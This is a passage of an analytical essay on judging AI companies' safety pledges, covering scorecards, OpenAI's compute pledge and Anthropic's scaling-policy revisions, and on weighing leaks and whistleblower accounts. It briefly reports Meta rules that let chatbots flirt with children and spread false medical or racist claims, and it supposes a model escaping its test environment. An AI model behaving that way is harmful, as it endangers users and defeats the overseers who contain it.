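| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% | 4 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% | 2 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 2 |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% | 4 |
| Reporting publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% | 7 |
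| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 2 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 |
| All commitments | 30 | 53% | 24 |

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The other companies scored much less. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, was lowest at 13%. No company earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

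The average of 34% for outside reports of flaws comes from two indicators. A company earned one point for setting up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses, and another for including AI systems in an existing bug bounty. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got both points, five companies got one and eight got none, so the average was

$$\frac{3\times100\%+5\times50\%+8\times0\%}{16}\approx34\%$$

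This low score is more informative than most. A bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that has one has a strong reason to publicise it. The same reasoning does not apply to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it protects them. The weights score is also less certain, because Wang and colleagues give Palantir full marks for protecting weights in their tables but zero in their text. A zero would make the average 17%, the figure in their summary.

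### How Anthropic got 24 points

Anthropic's score shows how much the details matter. It earned all seven points for public reporting, mostly from documents about its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and both points for bug bounties. It also earned all four points for marking AI-made audio and images, but only because it made no models that produce them. The researchers gave such companies full marks by default. If we leave out that commitment, Anthropic's score drops from 80% to

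$$\frac{24-4}{30-4}=\frac{20}{26}\approx77\%$$

Half of the 16 companies got these marks without having anything to mark, which helps to explain why the commitment averages 92%.

Anthropic lost a point on model weights because it had described tools for managing access without specifically saying that it restricted access to the weights. Yet in October 2024 it published a list of security measures, many already in place and the rest planned, that included keeping access to weights temporary and minimal. A stricter reader would still refuse the point, since the list was partly a plan and Anthropic called it non-binding. Anthropic lost two more points under research on societal risks, one because the researchers found nothing relevant on privacy and the other because they found no evidence that it empowered its trust and safety team. It got no points for helping with society's greatest challenges.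 Its courses on using Claude, for example, did not count because they were not aimed at students or workers.

Other judgements were close too. Amazon lost the point for testing the full range of risks because the researchers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself. They gave Anthropic the point, citing evidence that doesn't mention self-replication either, although elsewhere they credit Anthropic for publishing tests of it.

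The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. With only two possible scores, they would often have agreed by chance. If each gave a point about 53% of the time, the average in the final results, chance alone would produce agreement of about 50%. A common measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, is then roughly

$$\kappa=\frac{0.756-0.50}{1-0.50}\approx0.51$$

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The discussion afterwards no doubt improved the scores, but a gap of one or two points between companies, such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, means little.

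Larger gaps in scores are more reliable, although the scoring method exaggerates some of them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Companies could earn up to two points for membership alone, worth nearly 7 of those 33 percentage points. The rest of the gap probably reflects the members' greater resources and their focus on building large models. Some commitments are poorly suited to companies that mostly use other firms' models.

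### What the scores miss

The study's main limit is that it scores public disclosure, not conduct. A company received a zero when the researchers found no adequate document, though it may have kept its promise without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and the White House set up no way to monitor the others. Most of the promises that scored zero are therefore better described as unverifiable than as broken.

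Scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies have sometimes claimed more credit than the researchers gave them. Meta argued that it had met the commitment to share information by publishing details of its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty, but had not said that the bounty covered its AI systems. Both disputes arose because the commitments are vaguely worded, and a reasonable person could side with Meta. Asking companies directly doesn't solve the problem. When the journalist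 Melissa Heikkilä did so for MIT Technology Review in 2024, she reached broadly similar conclusions, but her evidence also came largely from the companies.

### Other scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on whether their safety practices are good enough, regardless of what they promised. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a voluntary company survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which covers preparation for the most extreme dangers.

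OpenAI's C is compatible with its 83% on the White House commitments, because a company can earn a point from Wang and colleagues by publishing evidence that it tests for a danger, even if an expert thinks the tests are far too weak. The experts' grades are better evidence of trustworthiness, but they depend more on the experts' own views. Some panel members run advocacy groups, and the institute organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. Someone who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated would probably have given higher grades for existential safety.

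Companies have objected that the index misses work they do out of public view. Google DeepMind told the Guardian that the July 2025 edition did not take account of all the company's safety efforts. The survey gives companies a chance to fill such gaps, although their answers are self-reported. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part for the first time in the December 2025 edition.

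Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index inspired the method of the White House study. The index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies. The Stanford team has let companies respond to draft scores, which reduces simple mistakes but doesn't resolve the larger objection that some secrecy is justified, for instance to stop rivals from copying a training method.

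| Scorecard | What earns a high score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, evidence to December 2024 | Published evidence of keeping the commitments | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Practices that the experts consider adequate | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Openness about building and using a model | IBM, 95 of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 of 100 |

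IBM scored only 53% on the White House commitments, exactly the average, so a company can be unusually open about its models and still say little about several of its promises. None of the three scorecards would show whether a company would keep a promise that had become expensive to keep, because that requires looking closely at individual promises.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, the company committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

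Many people remember this as a promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The words "secured to date" make it much smaller, because they fix the amount at the level of July 2023. If the company's capacity later grew tenfold, a fifth of the old capacity would be only

$$\frac{0.20\times1}{10}=2\%$$

of the new. The announcement also left it unclear whether the team would get that fifth throughout the four years or a smaller amount each year that added up to it. On the second reading, an even split would be 5% of the 2023 capacity a year. "Secured" could also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, and the company did not publish the total, so nobody outside could turn the percentage into a number of chips.

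The team lasted less than a year. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month, amid wider public criticism of how the company treated safety, and said it would spread the work across its research groups. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune that the team had never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Kahn's sources were people familiar with the team, and some may have had grievances, but their account fits what Leike had said publicly.

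OpenAI very probably broke the pledge as most people understood it, but the wording makes a strict breach impossible to prove from outside. The company made the promise when it announced a particular team, then refused that team the resources and later closed it. On the most literal reading, however, the four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI could count alignment work done elsewhere towards the total. It could settle much of the doubt by publishing the amount it had in mind and how much it has used since.

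### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models grew more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

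The last version before the change was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It required the ASL-3 safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. If Anthropic could not put these safeguards in place immediately, it would use equally effective temporary measures. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security met the standard.

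The pledge was firm but had an exception. In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to weaken the requirements for its own safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. By February 2026, the ASL-3 safeguards had been in use for nine months, so the pledge mattered mainly for more dangerous future models. Anthropic had said little about what safeguards those models would need.

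Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally", but it still promised to delay highly capable models in some circumstances.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
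|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until the required safeguards are in place | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause until the required safeguards are in place | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the footnote to lower its requirements | No promise to delay |

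The biggest change, shown in the last row, is that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer have to invoke and explain an exception to go ahead because of a reckless rival.

Anthropic also committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to having outside reviewers examine some of these reports. If it decided to go ahead largely because other companies' models already posed similar risks, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report. These commitments give outsiders more to read and check than before, but do not require Anthropic to stop.

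### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

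In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, it was much harder than the company had expected to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the safeguards that future models would need might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

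Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected that option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. This counts in its favour, since few outsiders would have noticed.

The timing of the change gives some reason for suspicion, however. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not meet one of the policy's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It also said that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out confidently. But crossing the threshold would not by itself have forced a pause. Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written argument that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The evidence better supports the view that Anthropic saw harder requirements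 approaching than that it was escaping one already due.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had largely given up hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also argued that breaking the commitments officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. The experts behind the Future of Life Institute's July index were harsher, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and accusing the industry of "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that voluntary safety rules had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

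The change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, lists some changes that strengthen the company's commitments and others that weaken them. In April the company clarified that it could pause even when the policy did not require it, and the text now adds that it would "strongly consider pausing". It also gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped sending completely unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and other staff get versions with minimal redactions.

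In July Anthropic also made a less noticeable edit that may matter more. Several of the remaining promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic specified that the overall pace of AI progress would have to rise, so a model would not count if AI tools greatly sped up research but other things slowed it enough to keep the overall pace the same. The change has a sensible argument behind it, since the danger in question is a runaway acceleration. But it also means that the promises to delay take effect later than some readers of the February text would have expected.

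### When a company may change its promises

Many of Anthropic's revisions to its safety promises seem to reflect what it learned after making them. The company extended the interval between tests because teams were rushing frequent tests instead of improving them. It stopped treating an early threshold for self-replication as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards after concluding that the danger at that level did not justify them. Holding a company to its 2023 guesses about how to test a 2026 model would not improve safety.

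The dropped pledge is harder to defend in this way. Mostly, Anthropic had changed its view of what competitors and governments would do, and it had foreseen the problem of competitors in the footnote. It had not discovered that its models were safer than it had thought. A promise to pause also matters most when rivals are close behind, because a company with a long lead loses little by waiting. The new policy keeps one promise that could set the company back, to delay if all close rivals have better safeguards, but drops the promise in the case that Anthropic itself considered likely.

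Anthropic's best reply is that pausing alone might make the world more dangerous, and that keeping a harmful promise isn't a virtue. That may be true, and someone who trusts the company's judgement and good will can accept the change to its pledge without much alarm. But people wanted a firm pledge so that they would not have to rely on that judgement when the company was under the most pressure.

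We can put this in terms of costs. Let *c* be what a pause would cost the company and *r* what breaking its promise would cost in reputation, staff and customers. A company that cares only about these costs will pause if

$$c<r$$

Suppose a company considers only its own losses, and would lose less by openly rewriting its promise to pause beforehand than by breaking it. It will then pause only if it would lose even less by pausing. Mowshowitz is right that revising a promise openly is more honest than breaking it secretly. Because open revision is more honest, it also does the company less harm, so a promise that a company can easily revise gives outsiders less assurance. Real companies also care about other things, including safety, and their leaders may pause even when the company would lose more by doing so.

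Anthropic slowed down to some degree nine months after dropping the pledge. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay shows that a company can slow down without a rule that forces it to. But Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if a pause threatened its lead.

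In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) argued that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that even its best practices remain "woefully inadequate". Amodei also called for a law to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would be close to the old pledge but apply to everyone, which suggests that he still accepts the principle and objects mainly to following it alone.

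A company could offer more assurance, while still leaving room for learning, by limiting how it changes its promises. It could give several months' notice before weakening a promise, require an independent body's consent, or exempt models already in training from the change. Anthropic has instead reduced the notice it must give. Version 2.2 of its policy required it to publish a new text before any change took effect, but since version 3.0 it can publish on the same day. Its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them.

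## How to weigh investigative reporting and leaks

Scorecards of company promises mostly use what the companies publish about themselves. OpenAI's safety team did not receive the computing power it was promised, and the public learned this only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter. Such stories can be better evidence of a company's integrity than its own documents. They can also be one-sided or wrong, and readers can rarely question their sources.

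### How inside information gets out

Some employees give documents to a reporter, as somebody did with OpenAI's exit paperwork in 2024 and Meta's chatbot rules in 2025. Others describe what they saw, under their own names or anonymously, or sign an open letter with colleagues. Lawsuits force companies to hand over emails and diaries, which the other side may quote in court filings.

Companies also expose information by accident, for instance by leaving a draft announcement on an unsecured server. Sometimes the material is in a public record that nobody has checked. In 2021, a filing with the US financial regulator still listed Sam Altman as chairman of Y Combinator, a startup investor, although he had given up its presidency by 2019. Altman says he learned of this much later, according to a New Yorker passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026).

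Readers cannot look up an anonymous source's history and interests as they can a named source's, so they have to rely on the reporter's judgement. But anonymous sources can talk while they still work at the company, and they often know more about what is happening now.

### What keeps employees quiet

Technology companies commonly require confidentiality agreements, which protect secrets such as training methods. A non-disparagement agreement forbids even criticism that is true and reveals no secrets. Either can bind people after they leave.

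AI developers pay staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, over several years, and the risk of losing it makes these agreements more effective. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo took a risk few people can afford in 2024, when he put nearly $2 million of vested equity at stake by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement.

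Employees may also fear for their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either. That uncertainty alone could make them more cautious.

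These pressures make silence hard to interpret, because former employees may stay silent whether they are content or alarmed. In May 2024 several important people left OpenAI and said little about why. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who uncovered the exit agreements, wrote that "speculation filled the void" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

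Counting scandals is a poor way to compare developers because the share of lapses that leak can differ between companies. Suppose one company has 10 serious safety lapses and half of them leak, while another has 20 and a tenth of them leak. The public will hear about five lapses at the first company and two at the second, and will probably trust the second more, even though it had twice as many.

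### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

The United States has no general federal law protecting whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, explain that federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but generally protects private-sector employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Many dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model would break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems, and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them.

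California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report a violation to the authorities, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Some of the promises in safety frameworks therefore now have legal force.

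Whistleblower protection is narrower when the danger breaks no law. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide whether that means everyone who works on information security or just a small safety team. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, although AI developers often hire them to look for dangers in their models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had weakened the safeguards critics wanted.

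| | California's SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that employees may report | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
| Who may receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate | Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's boss, among others |
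| What happens after retaliation | The employee can sue for damages and a court order, and the state can fine the company up to $10,000 per violation | The employee can get the job back and double the lost pay |

The $10,000 fine is tiny for the companies it applies to. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company with that much revenue takes in $10,000 about every eleven minutes. A lawsuit is a stronger deterrent. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

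SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the developer must update the whistleblower every month and its officers and directors at least every quarter, except any director accused in the report. Directors who receive these updates cannot easily claim later that they were unaware of the report.

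Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither the bill nor the amendment had become law as of August 2026. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, identified gaps in the protections in Grassley's bill, including for outside evaluators who test models under contract and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

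A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override state laws regulating the most advanced AI developers. If it overrode the duties in California's SB 53, employees there would have fewer violations to report.

SB 53 does not list journalists among the people who may receive a report, so it would not have protected whoever gave Meta's chatbot rules to Reuters, even if it had been in force at the time. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that SB 53 does forbid contracts that stop employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law. OpenAI could not now use an exit agreement to keep such a report from the attorney general, but SB 53 would not by itself free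 a former employee to criticise the company in a newspaper.

### Questions to ask about a story

Readers can first check whether the reporter has a document or somebody's recollection. Memories change, especially after a quarrel, while a document stays the same, and the reporter can ask the company whether it is genuine. A contract shows what terms a company offered, but a memo accusing an executive of lying shows only what its writer believed at the time, and the writer may have been wrong.

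Genuine documents can also mislead when quoted selectively. In *The truth Elon left out* (January 2026), OpenAI complained that Elon Musk, who was suing the company, had "cherry-picked" snippets from the private journal of its co-founder Greg Brockman. OpenAI published longer passages that it said gave a very different picture. But OpenAI also had an interest in which passages it chose, so a careful reader would want the complete entries.

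The number of sources matters only if they know things independently. Suppose that each source is three times as likely to make an allegation if it is true as if it is false. Five independent sources would multiply the odds that it is true by

$$3^5=243$$

If all five heard it from the same person, the odds would rise only threefold. Most cases lie in between, because colleagues talk to one another and may come to share an interpretation of events that each saw.

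A source's motives are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but seldom a reason to discard it. Nearly everyone who knows an AI developer well has worked there, owns shares in it, does business with it or competes with it. People who defend the company may have as much at stake as its critics. Notes someone wrote before becoming a rival deserve more weight than memories they offered afterwards.

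A company's reply to a story can narrow the dispute. The company may deny that something happened, accept the facts but dispute their meaning, or apologise without saying what it knew. Only the first of these contradicts the story. Later events can also help readers judge the story, such as the company changing the policy in question, other reporters independently finding the same thing, or witnesses repeating their accounts under oath.

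### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Vox published Piper's first story about what OpenAI required of departing employees. Piper had seen an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. Employees who refused to sign the agreement or later broke it could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

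Neither Altman nor Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, disputed that the threat was in the paperwork. Altman replied the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", Business Insider reported. He apologised for the provision and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have", according to Gizmodo. Kwon told staff that the provision had been there since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

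Piper's second story, on 22 May, was about what the executives had known. Vox had obtained hundreds of pages of documents and reproduced the most important ones, so readers could check the wording. In two cases, the offer to the departing employee expired after seven days. Under a separation letter, people with vested equity were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep it. Kwon had signed that letter, according to extracts posted by Hasnain. Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that handled OpenAI's equity. Vox found several passages in them that gave the company almost arbitrary power over that equity.

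The signatures show that both men could have known about the clauses, but not that either had read and understood them, since executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare. The evidence is stronger against Kwon, because the letter put the threat in a single plain sentence. The documents do not show whether Altman knew, but neither possibility is reassuring about how OpenAI was run. If he knew, his apology was dishonest, and if he did not, he had failed for years to notice how his company was silencing former staff.

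OpenAI then told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, according to a CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*. It also said that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones. The company may well never have taken anyone's equity, but the threat alone could have kept people quiet. According to Kwon, someone at OpenAI had found the problem about a month before. The company publicly promised to fix it only after Vox's story.

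Some later accounts exaggerated the evidence. The newsletter Creators' AI wrote that Altman had told the public he had no idea the agreements existed, but he had said he didn't know about the threat to take back equity. It would be much harder to believe a chief executive who claimed never to have heard of his company's exit agreements.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter contained no leaked documents, but it added evidence that the complaint was not limited to one company, and it turned an argument about OpenAI's contracts into a demand for general whistleblower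 protection.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. They also allowed it to produce false medical information and to help a user argue that Black people were less intelligent than white people, according to the Reuters story carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

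This is the easiest of the three cases to judge on the central facts, because Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesman said the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to release the new version of the document.

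The passages are hard to accept as a mere error because, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Perhaps some of them did not read all 200 pages closely, which would make the approval a failure of competence more than of good will. Even so, Meta would have told the people training its chatbots that this behaviour was acceptable.

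The document could not show how often chatbots behaved this way, and the standards described in it were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" outputs, by its own wording. But the Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, and the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action had issued a warning about the chatbot four months earlier, as Common Dreams noted. Outsiders had seen what the product did, and the leak showed that the company's rules permitted it. Together, the two kinds of evidence are much stronger than either alone, because Meta could have dismissed the behaviour on its own as a malfunction, or the rules on their own as a badly worded draft.

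Senator Markey's office published a letter to Meta that called the standards "inexplicable" and "unacceptable" and said Meta revised them only after the report made them public. Reuters had written that Meta removed the passages after receiving questions from the news agency, before the story appeared. The error is small, but it makes Meta look slightly worse than the original report did.

Willison (2025) argued that documents like the one leaked from Meta are some of the best available descriptions of how a company intends its chatbots to behave, and that developers usually keep them confidential. If Meta had published its rules, parents and regulators could have objected without waiting for a leak.

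### The New Yorker on Sam Altman

Two works from 2025 brought together much of what was known about OpenAI. *Empire of AI*, by the journalist Karen Hao, drew on unusual access to the company and on interviews with people ranging from its leaders to entry-level workers around the world, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. It included people whom most stories about the company's leadership leave out. *The OpenAI Files*, an online collection by two advocacy groups, gathered contracts, leaks and public statements in one place. That made the record easier to check, but a document that appears in both Vox's story and a collection is still one piece of evidence.

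In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation in The New Yorker, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" They spent more than a year on it and spoke to over 100 people close to Altman. They obtained memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and notes by Dario Amodei, who worked there before he co-founded Anthropic. Farrow and Marantz described the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever's memos had helped persuade the board to fire Altman in November 2023.

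The central allegation was that Altman told different people whatever they wanted to hear, and that those who worked with him could not rely on what he said. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz gave examples that varied greatly in importance. Some people alleged that Altman had deceived board members and executives about what safety testing a product needed, or had concealed some of his financial interests. One trivial story was that he had claimed to be a champion table-tennis player and turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said the claim was probably a joke.

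The allegation about safety testing matters most for judging whether OpenAI deserves trust, since a board cannot oversee a release if its information is false. Documents could confirm the allegation by showing which tests the company required, what Altman told the board and when.

The memos and notes are documents, but much of their content is people's judgement of a colleague. They are more credible because Sutskever and Amodei wrote them while still working at OpenAI, before running rival companies gave them a reason to damage it. But the two were not neutral even then. According to one person's account, Altman once accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, of plotting against him, and named another executive as his source. When that executive came in and denied having said it, Altman denied having made the claim. Such an experience would have given Amodei reason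 both to keep notes and to interpret Altman's later conduct harshly.

An investigation based on more than 100 interviews may have far fewer witnesses to any single event. Sources may have heard the same stories from one another, and people with a complaint may have been more willing to talk. Several friends of the programmer Aaron Swartz recalled that, before his death in 2013, he had warned them never to trust Altman. He probably did give the warning, since several people remembered it, but it was one man's opinion, and nobody can now ask him what he based it on.

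The New Yorker reported that Altman left Y Combinator because the partners mistrusted him, citing several of the firm's founders and partners and records made at the time. It also reported that Paul Graham, the firm's founder, had told colleagues Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Graham publicly disputed part of the story. He said Altman had not been removed, only asked to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. He remembered making a narrower remark, that Altman must have been "either out of touch or lying to us" when he told Graham the partners were happy.

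Graham's reply is specific and he was directly involved, so it weakens the claim that the partners forced Altman out, but it does not refute the claim that they were unhappy. Daring Fireball found it telling that Graham had not called Altman honest. That omission seems like weak evidence, since Graham was correcting an account of his own actions and had no need to judge Altman's character.

An unnamed senior executive at Microsoft, a business partner of OpenAI, also complained that Altman had "misrepresented, distorted, renegotiated, reneged on agreements". One dispute was over a deal with Amazon that OpenAI announced on the same day it reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive rights to provide certain services. OpenAI said the two arrangements were compatible, and Microsoft said officially that it was confident OpenAI understood its obligations. The executive may have been more candid in private,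 or trying to gain an advantage in a negotiation. A reader with both contracts could decide whether they conflict without judging Altman's honesty.

Altman cooperated with the reporters and spoke to them more than a dozen times. He acknowledged that he avoided conflict and liked to please people, said he had changed over time, and attributed his shifting positions partly to changing circumstances. Another serious allegation was that OpenAI's leaders had considered playing world powers against one another for access to advanced AI. The company replied that this was just one of many ideas and that it never happened. That reply confirms that the company discussed the idea, but does not show how seriously.

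Marantz said that the memos showed a pattern of behaviour but contained no single "smoking gun". He and Farrow also investigated lurid claims about Altman's private life, which rivals were circulating, and found no evidence for the most serious of them. Farrow said that intermediaries of Elon Musk, some of them paid by Musk, had pushed such claims in dossiers. The reporters are more credible for having rejected a sensational story that powerful people wanted them to print. Farrow also said that he did not regard Altman as a villain and thought Altman often believed what he was saying at the time.

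A pattern of incidents can be good evidence of dishonesty even if each incident has an innocent explanation. But it is hard to know how unusual the pattern around Altman is. If reporters spent a year interviewing 100 people around another chief executive with as many rivals and former colleagues, they would also find accusations of dishonesty. Farrow said he had never worked on a story where people raised the same concern so often, which is some evidence that Altman is unusual. That evidence would be stronger if someone had investigated the heads of the other developers as thoroughly.

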